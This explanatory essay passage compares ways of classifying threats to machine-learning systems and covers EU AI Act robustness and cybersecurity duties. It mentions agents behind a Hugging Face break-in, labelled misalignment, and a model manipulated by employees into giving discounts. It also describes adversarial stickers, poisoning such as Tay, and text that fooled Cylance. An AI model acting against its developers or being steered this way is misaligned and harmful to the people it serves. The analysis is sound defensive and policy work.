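L is the defender's loss and G is the attacker's gain. The two can differ, since a fraudster wants money and may not care how much trouble the victim has. In this calculation, the carmaker compares the losses that remain after attackers have responded, which are 90 with A and 92 with B.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) supported much of this criticism. The committee accepted breaking a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. It also accepted multiplying the three for some natural hazards, where they can be independent, but concluded that for terrorism the product often "does not apply and should not be used".

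The formula can work for natural hazards such as floods because forecasters can estimate the threat from records of river flow, the vulnerability from the strength of the levees, and the consequence from the value of the buildings behind them. Engineers can then check the results against later floods. According to the National Research Council, forecasters may have used the formula for floods on the Thames as early as the nineteenth century. Even these mature assessments are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten. If the carmaker's figures were that uncertain, it would be impossible to say whether 60 is really more than 40.

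Natural hazards can involve feedback too. The committee notes that better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when the protection fails. Owners of a car with a better camera may likewise drive more often in fog. If the extra driving reduced A's saving from 30 to below 28, B would again be the better purchase, even with attackers who adapt.

The committee advised the department not to combine terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk. It was more optimistic about comparing options for reducing risk, because one option may help against several hazards at once. Defence B is such an option. Meanwhile, the government had cut the weight of threat in its formula for some grant programmes from 0.20 to 0.10, so that the rankings would depend less on assumptions about attackers.

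### The replies from risk analysts

Some risk analysts disagreed that attackers need different treatment. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended expected consequences as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that in this respect an attack is not fundamentally different from a storm or an equipment failure.

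In response, Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, pointed out that an attacker may read the analysis. If experts rank five attacks by likelihood, an attacker who expects the top two to be well defended and the bottom two to fail will choose the third, and the ranking will be wrong because the attacker read it. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they rate most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would prove correct.

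Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack plans X and Y (which they call A and B) have a 30% and a 60% chance of success. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000.

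Without further information, the attacker chooses Y, so the defender should protect heavily against Y. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether Y would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker carries it out. Otherwise the attacker tries X, which succeeds 30% of the time. In this scenario, heavy protection against Y saves an expected 540,000 lives, while light protection against both saves 576,000.

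The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from their figures. In the last row, the attacker prefers X if both plans would work.

| What the attacker can find out first | Heavy protection against Y | Light protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether Y would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here is light protection against both plans. This choice leads to an extra 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing useful.

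Ezell and a colleague replied in a letter, which *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) quotes and answers. The letter called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have. The letter also objected that nobody had shown methods tested on toy examples would work for real terrorism risks. Brown and Cox replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

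Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but the objection about scale still matters to anyone choosing a method, because a counterexample shows that the formula can mislead without showing how often it does. A two-level model can mislead too if the defender is wrong about the attacker's aims or options. Brown and Cox also cite research in which experts' probabilities for political and military events were slightly less useful than random guesses. That is a reason to distrust precise threat figures, although the research did not cover attacks on software.

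A compromise is possible. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007), published a year before Cox's article, proposes a framework that still estimates threat, vulnerability and consequence but allows for attackers changing their preferences in response to security spending. The carmaker could similarly estimate random and environmental losses from ordinary frequencies and recalculate the hostile loss for each defence.

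### The case that most companies can wait

Whichever formula the carmaker uses, it needs a rough estimate of how often attacks happen. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argued that attacks are too rare, or too easy to stop by other means, for most companies to need attack-resistant models. Raff and colleagues had already made the argument in a 2023 preprint, so much of their evidence is older than the publication date suggests.

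Their case rests on a comparison of costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy it would lose if engineers made it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c and an error caused by an attack costs r times as much. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The robust model makes errors at the same rate on attacked inputs as on any others. The expected cost of errors per input is then

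ordinary model: c(1 − p)(1 − A) + rcp

robust model: c(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + rcp(1 − A + z)

The two are equal when

z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

If all errors are equally serious, r is 1 and this reduces to z = pA. Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate when 1% of its inputs are attacks. A robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. The table extends the calculation to rarer and more serious attacks.

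| Share of inputs that are attacks | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy, equal costs | The same, if an attack error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 percentage points | 48 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 points | 0.94 points |
| 1 in a million | 0.000095 points | 0.0095 points |

In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training lowered a small image classifier's accuracy by about eight percentage points. If all errors were equally serious and accuracy were 95%, about one input in 12 would have to be an attack to justify that loss.

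Robust training also costs more, with Raff and colleagues putting the extra computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. If the extra cost is D per prediction and all errors cost c, the robust model pays for itself only when

c > D / (pA − z)

and only if pA is greater than z. When z is larger, the robust model makes more errors overall, so it would be a bad purchase even if the training were free.

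A company may not be able to assume that accidental and hostile errors do equal harm. Raff and colleagues contrast an ordinary mistaken loan, which a bank can try to recover in court, with a loan to a fraudster who has already moved the money abroad. For the carmaker, a misread stop sign does similar damage whether fog or a sticker caused it, but an attacker can choose the most dangerous junction. So r depends on where attackers strike as well as on what they do.

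### What the case studies support

Raff and colleagues rate nine combinations of attack type and attacker knowledge. They consider evasion realistic, poisoning unrealistic, and extraction of the model or its training data solvable by other means when the attacker has little or partial knowledge. They rate all attacks that require full knowledge impractical, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For example, an intruder in a hospital's computers could change a diagnosis in the patient's record instead of altering the scan. These ratings are the researchers' judgement of what an average company faces, not measured frequencies.

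Raff and colleagues also examine eight published cases and see a cheaper remedy than a robust model in most of them. In China, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition in a government tax system and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key. In another case, researchers copied a translation service for one pair of languages by sending it sentences. An attacker would have to repeat this over 5,000 times to copy a service with more than 100 languages, so building a new service might be easier.

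The antivirus product Cylance was an exception. Researchers found text that made the program treat a file as safe, then added it to malicious files. Raff and colleagues saw robust learning as one of the few workable remedies, since anyone could buy the product and study it at home.

A road-sign classifier is more like Cylance's product than an online translation service, because the carmaker sells the model inside every car. An attacker can buy a car, take out the computer and test stickers in a garage. Attacks on road signs are also a form of evasion, which Raff and colleagues rate as realistic. Their conclusion about most companies therefore gives this carmaker little reassurance. They recommend robust models for some organisations, including banks, governments and suppliers whose models other companies build into their products.

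Some of their cheaper defences would still help the carmaker. It could cryptographically sign each training photograph together with its label. Checking the signature would reveal later tampering or accidental corruption, but not a label that was wrong from the start. The carmaker could also retrain the model regularly, so that stickers designed for the old version work less well.

### What practitioners and incident reports reveal

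Attackers can only use the access that companies give them. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey about that access of 271 people who worked directly with AI. It covered the six most studied attacks, including poisoning, evasion and model stealing. The conditions for all six existed in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had too much access, such as control of a large share of the training data or unlimited queries. If outsiders can alter only 1% of a company's data, most published poisoning attacks would not work as described.

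This only partly supports Raff and colleagues. Grosse and colleagues note that some attacks need little data or few queries, so companies still need defences. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities. The answers describe what outsiders could reach, not how often anyone attacked. A company may also be more exposed than its staff realise.

Counts of incidents measure something closer to frequency, but the carmaker still can't use them to calculate p, the number of attacks divided by the number of predictions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's share of intentional incidents, about half, doesn't give a value for p because an incident collection includes only some of the attacks and doesn't record how many predictions were made.

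### Why few reports may not mean few attacks

An attack appears in a public collection only if the victim notices it and somebody reports it. In a hypothetical case where companies noticed one attack in ten and reported one in five of those, each report would represent 50 attacks. Nobody knows the real figures, and they probably differ between kinds of attack. A successful evasion can look exactly like an ordinary error. If a sticker on a stop sign causes a car to drive past it, and the sticker is gone by the time anyone checks, the engineers have no reason to suspect an attack.

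Companies that aren't looking for attacks are even less likely to report them. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models, and other studies in which most practitioners knew nothing about attacks on machine learning. They use these findings to show how poorly prepared companies are, but the findings also make the lack of reports weaker evidence that attacks are rare.

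The choice of cases also matters. Raff and colleagues took most of their examples from a public list and left out any that had no other detailed source or relied entirely on human effort. This excluded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations until Twitter users taught it to produce racist messages. Tay is a case of poisoning, as is the mass mailing that tried to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Crude attacks matter as much as sophisticated ones when deciding which defences to buy, so a rating of "unrealistic" for poisoning is hard to defend for systems that learn from the public, even if it is reasonable for a company that controls its training data.

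The carmaker could collect its own evidence by checking a random sample of predictions against carefully established correct answers, as Raff and colleagues suggest. As with tests for random noise, finding no attacks in 3,000 independent predictions would support a claim that attacks affect fewer than one prediction in a thousand, provided that the checkers would recognise an attack. At that rate, if all errors were equally harmful, a defence would be justified only if it reduced accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. However, the sample would almost certainly miss an attack on a single junction on a single night, which could still cause a fatal crash.

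Past attack rates are also a poor guide if attacks become easier to carry out. Raff and colleagues concede that a company which improves only its standard security will eventually leave its model as the easiest target, so they recommend including robustness in long-term plans. They also ask how dangerous attacks could become if machine learning automated the search for weaknesses. The break-in at Hugging Face was only one case of such automation, and the agents were not trying to fool a classifier, but it means defenders can rely less on the limited skill and patience of human attackers to keep the number of attacks down.

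### Scoring single weaknesses

The carmaker could score each weakness separately instead of ranking the classes. The standard severity score for software flaws runs from 0 to 10 and doesn't depend on whether chance, weather or an attacker triggers the flaw. Noise, fog and stickers can all push a stop-sign photograph across the decision boundary if it lies close by. Engineers can treat this closeness as one weakness, without assigning it to a class or splitting its losses between classes.

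But a severity score measures only part of risk. It is based on a reasonable worst case, so many weaknesses in the road-sign classifier would score near the maximum, as gradient descent did when Spring and colleagues scored it. The scores would then give the carmaker little help in choosing which to fix first. They also leave out what a repair costs and how much loss it would prevent. A weakness that scores 7 and has a cheap, complete fix may deserve funding before one that scores 10 and that engineers can only slightly reduce.

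Scores are more useful for deciding which weaknesses to examine first. A carmaker with 200 known weaknesses can't estimate the yearly loss from each, but it can start with those that might cause a crash and work out how much particular defences against them would save.

### Grouping threats by the defence that answers them

The carmaker could also group threats by what it could do about them. In April 2025 Google DeepMind grouped the risks of highly capable AI systems this way, into misuse by people, misalignment (a system knowingly acts against its developers' intentions), mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from interactions where no single party is at fault. The break-in at Hugging Face was hard to label as hostile or accidental, but it fits the misalignment group, and the developer can respond by restricting and monitoring what its agents do.

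For a road-sign classifier, the groups would be more specific. Error-correcting memory protects against bit flips, whether particles or an attacker cause them. The map check catches many kinds of misread signs, and signed training data reveals changes to stored labels. MITRE's method for computer systems is arranged similarly, with a catalogue of attack routes linked to a catalogue of countermeasures. One threat can be linked to several countermeasures, so it doesn't have to fit into a single group.

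This arrangement makes it easier to see what B would save across the three classes, but the engineers still have to estimate the amounts. Some may be negative, as when training a classifier against attacks makes it perform worse in fog. The engineers also need to ask who is behind a threat, because error-correcting memory that reliably repairs chance errors can fail when an attacker keeps causing more of them.

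A list organised by defences can also leave out threats with no known defence. If the carmaker has no way to recognise a newly designed stop sign, that threat does not fit on the list, even though it may cause a large loss. The engineers can add a group for threats without a defence and estimate those losses too. The remedy may then be to keep the cars out of a country until the classifier has learned its signs.

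## How law and standards divide the classes

How regulators group threats determines what a company has to prove before it can sell a system. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts random and environmental threats under a duty of robustness and hostile threats under a duty of cybersecurity. Both duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components in regulated products and software that helps decide who gets a job.

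### The two paragraphs of Article 15

Both duties are in Article 15 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change what it is used for, what it produces or how well it works. The attacks it lists include data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

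Paragraph 4 covers both faults within the system, such as a flipped memory bit, and conditions of the environment, such as fog. ISO/IEC 27005 and NIST's risk guide instead label environmental threats separately. Paragraph 4 suggests technical redundancy as a remedy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Spare chips do little against fog, but a fail-safe plan, such as handing control to the driver, can help both in fog and after a hardware fault.

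The redesigned stop sign fits the wording less well because it isn't an error or a fault, and it is an inconsistency only in the loose sense that it differs from the training photographs. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles but impose no duties, support a broad reading. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 75* page lists "unexpected situations" alongside errors, faults and inconsistencies as possible causes of trouble. Article 15 also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and it would be hard to claim that a classifier does so if it fails whenever a country changes its signs.

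Article 15 does not bind the carmaker directly, because the Act leaves cars and some other products mostly to their own sectoral laws. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, those laws will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, so the two paragraphs indicate what the carmaker can expect. A road authority that used the same classifier as a safety component in managing traffic would come under Article 15 directly.

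### Legal terms and research terms

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match the Act's term "robustness" in paragraph 4 with what machine learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and "cybersecurity" in paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. In their analysis, both duties require resilience against disruptions to performance, and which duty applies depends on the cause of the disruption. Much of the research on "robustness" is about adversarial examples, so a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) may need that research for its cybersecurity documentation.

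The two duties also differ in strength. Nolte and colleagues contrast "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 with "resilient" in paragraph 5. Taken literally, paragraph 5 is stricter, and probably no image classifier could meet it, because adaptive attackers have broken most published defences. But paragraph 5 also limits the technical solutions to those appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a court is unlikely to expect perfection. Neither paragraph specifies an acceptable error rate or how large a disturbance a system must withstand.

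Nolte and colleagues also compare the Act with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt network and information systems. Like NIST's definition of a threat, this includes accidents, so a power cut could be a cybersecurity matter under one EU law and a robustness matter under another.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves another gap, because an engineer who plants a backdoor works for the company and a customer who manipulates a chatbot has permission to use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees got it to give them steep discounts, and it did not detect that they were exploiting its pricing. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but customers could manipulate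 a high-risk system in the same way. A court could decide that such people exceed their authorisation and count as unauthorised third parties. Otherwise, their actions would have to fit under paragraph 4, as inconsistencies that arise from interaction with people.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning very capable models whose failures could affect the EU as a whole. It has applied since 2 August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The evaluation includes adversarial testing (European Commission, *Recital 114*). Providers must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*).

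Article 55 has no separate duty of robustness. When a model's answers get worse because users have started asking different questions, the article applies only if the decline creates a systemic risk. A company that builds a high-risk system on the model still has to meet both paragraphs of Article 15, so it may have to prove that the system is robust without any equivalent proof from the model's provider.

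Providers of these models can rely on a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does little to address the malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code contains extensive measures against it. They also consider accuracy, consistency and robustness poor measures of how well an agent performs its tasks, though robustness is the best of the three.

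### Robustness of what, and to what

Because Article 15 sets no thresholds, someone has to decide what a system must withstand and how well. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, propose that standards make providers answer two questions. "Robustness of what" asks which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and "robustness to what" asks which disturbances it has to survive. In symbols, a system passes if

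M(normal conditions) − M(disturbed conditions) ≤ τ

where M is the chosen measure of performance and τ is the largest acceptable drop. The first question determines M and the second determines the disturbed conditions. The choice of M depends on which errors matter. For a video filter that protects children, wrongly blocking a harmless film is better than showing a harmful one, while a shop looking for thieves may accept false alarms.

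Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical studies to show how much the second answer can vary. In one, researchers tested a classifier for kidney cancer against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, they trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups used the same type of neural network and the same performance measure, but neither group's test would have revealed much about the threat the other group studied.

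The proposal uses the single term "robustness" for both attacks and natural changes, while the Act reserves it for paragraph 4. The proposal describes a disturbance by its form, so a provider can specify a sticker of a certain size without guessing who might put it up. It does not determine τ. Tamponi and colleagues want standards for each field to list the relevant disturbances, with a shared collection of methods that providers can add to. Such a list would become outdated faster for attacks than for weather, because attackers can choose a disturbance that isn't on it.

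### One sticker under both paragraphs

Suppose a teenager puts a sticker on a stop sign as a joke, without thinking about cars' software, and a car's classifier mistakes the sign for a speed limit sign. Later, someone who has tested stickers on the same classifier puts an identical one in the same place, and another car makes the same mistake. If the two paragraphs applied to the car, the first sticker would be a disturbance in the environment under paragraph 4, and the second would be an adversarial example under paragraph 5.

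| | Prank | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Robustness (paragraph 4) | Cybersecurity (paragraph 5) |
| Test | Stickers placed as vandals usually place them | The most harmful sticker that an adaptive search can find for each sign |
| Measure | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack found |
| Evidence | Robustness test report and fail-safe plan | Security test report and measures to detect and respond to attacks |

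Suppose the classifier reads 99.9% of clean signs correctly, 99.5% of signs with ordinary vandals' stickers and 40% of signs with stickers from the search. If the largest acceptable drop is one percentage point, the classifier passes the test with vandals' stickers, where accuracy drops by 0.4 points, and fails the test with stickers from the search, where it drops by 59.9 points.

The duties concern the system's design, so the provider needs evidence of both robustness and cybersecurity before any incident occurs. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, has separate entries for robustness tests and cybersecurity tests. The entries are yes-or-no, so they record whether somebody carried out a test but not whether the test was hard enough.

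Some providers can show that they meet the second duty by complying with another law. The Omnibus added a rule to the Act for high-risk systems that also come under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Systems that meet that law's conditions are treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The European Commission's *Recital 77* page explains that the security assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The rule doesn't cover robustness, so the provider would still need separate evidence about the teenager's sticker.

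The law is least clear about people who deliberately cause an error but may intend no harm, such as someone testing whether a sticker will make a self-driving car misread a sign. They are trying to change the system's output without permission, which fits paragraph 5, but the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 76* page refers to "malicious third parties". Only the article is binding, so its broader wording should prevail. The Act also doesn't define a system vulnerability, and a provider could argue that an ordinary misreading is an error under paragraph 4 even when somebody caused it deliberately.

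After a crash, investigators would want to know which test should have caught the problem. The two stickers look the same in a photograph, so the answer could depend on an intention that nobody can observe.

### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to fill in the missing detail. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it complies with the requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

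prEN 18282 is a draft European standard on cybersecurity. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page on the draft by the German standards body DIN, describes objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately deals with a vulnerability. The draft's scope repeats the attacks listed in paragraph 5. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists 7 May 2026 as the date the draft went out for comment and 12 January 2027 as its publication date. The Commission would still have to review it before citing it.

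Robustness is covered by a broader document, the AI trustworthiness framework, which the Council of the European Union's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* lists separately from cybersecurity. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists parts of the framework as still under development, while the quality management standard came out in 2026. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted as of November 2025 was a general overview of methods for neural networks. A planned addition to the same series would cover both attacks and distribution shift, which the Act separates.

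The standards are late; Tamponi and colleagues give 30 April 2025 as the original deadline. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the final formal vote if the earlier consultation goes well. In that case, the drafters address comments from the consultation in the next version, so the first edition could contain flaws that experts have already pointed out.

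The delay is one reason the Omnibus postponed the duties. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU safety laws to which the Act applies directly. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. A model of system already on the market before the date that applies to it can stay on sale without meeting either duty, unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

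That exemption could discourage providers from fixing their systems. If retraining a classifier to resist a new sticker counted as a significant change, the provider would have to bring the whole system up to the Act's requirements, while a competitor that did not retrain its classifier would not.

### Whether the duties should be separate

The best reason for two duties is that they require different skills. An engineer who can estimate how often a car will meet fog may not know how to design an attack that gets around a defence. The standards committee reflects this, since its cybersecurity group works with the EU's cybersecurity agency, an existing committee on information security and ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body (Hallensleben, 2025). A single robustness duty could also let a provider submit thousands of tests with random noise and never look for the worst case.

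Separate duties become a problem when one change affects both results. For example, adversarial training can make a classifier perform worse in fog. If the security team tests the retrained version and the robustness team tests the old one, both teams can report a pass even though neither version passes both tests. Standards could prevent this by requiring both teams to test the same version and repeat both tests after every retraining.

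Keeping two files also makes it easier to overlook threats that fit neither description well, such as sabotage by an employee or manipulation by a paying customer. The robustness team may leave them out because they are deliberate, and the security team may leave them out because the person had permission to use the system. To close this gap, a provider can keep one list of weaknesses for both teams and name someone responsible for each entry, without waiting for a court to interpret the Act.
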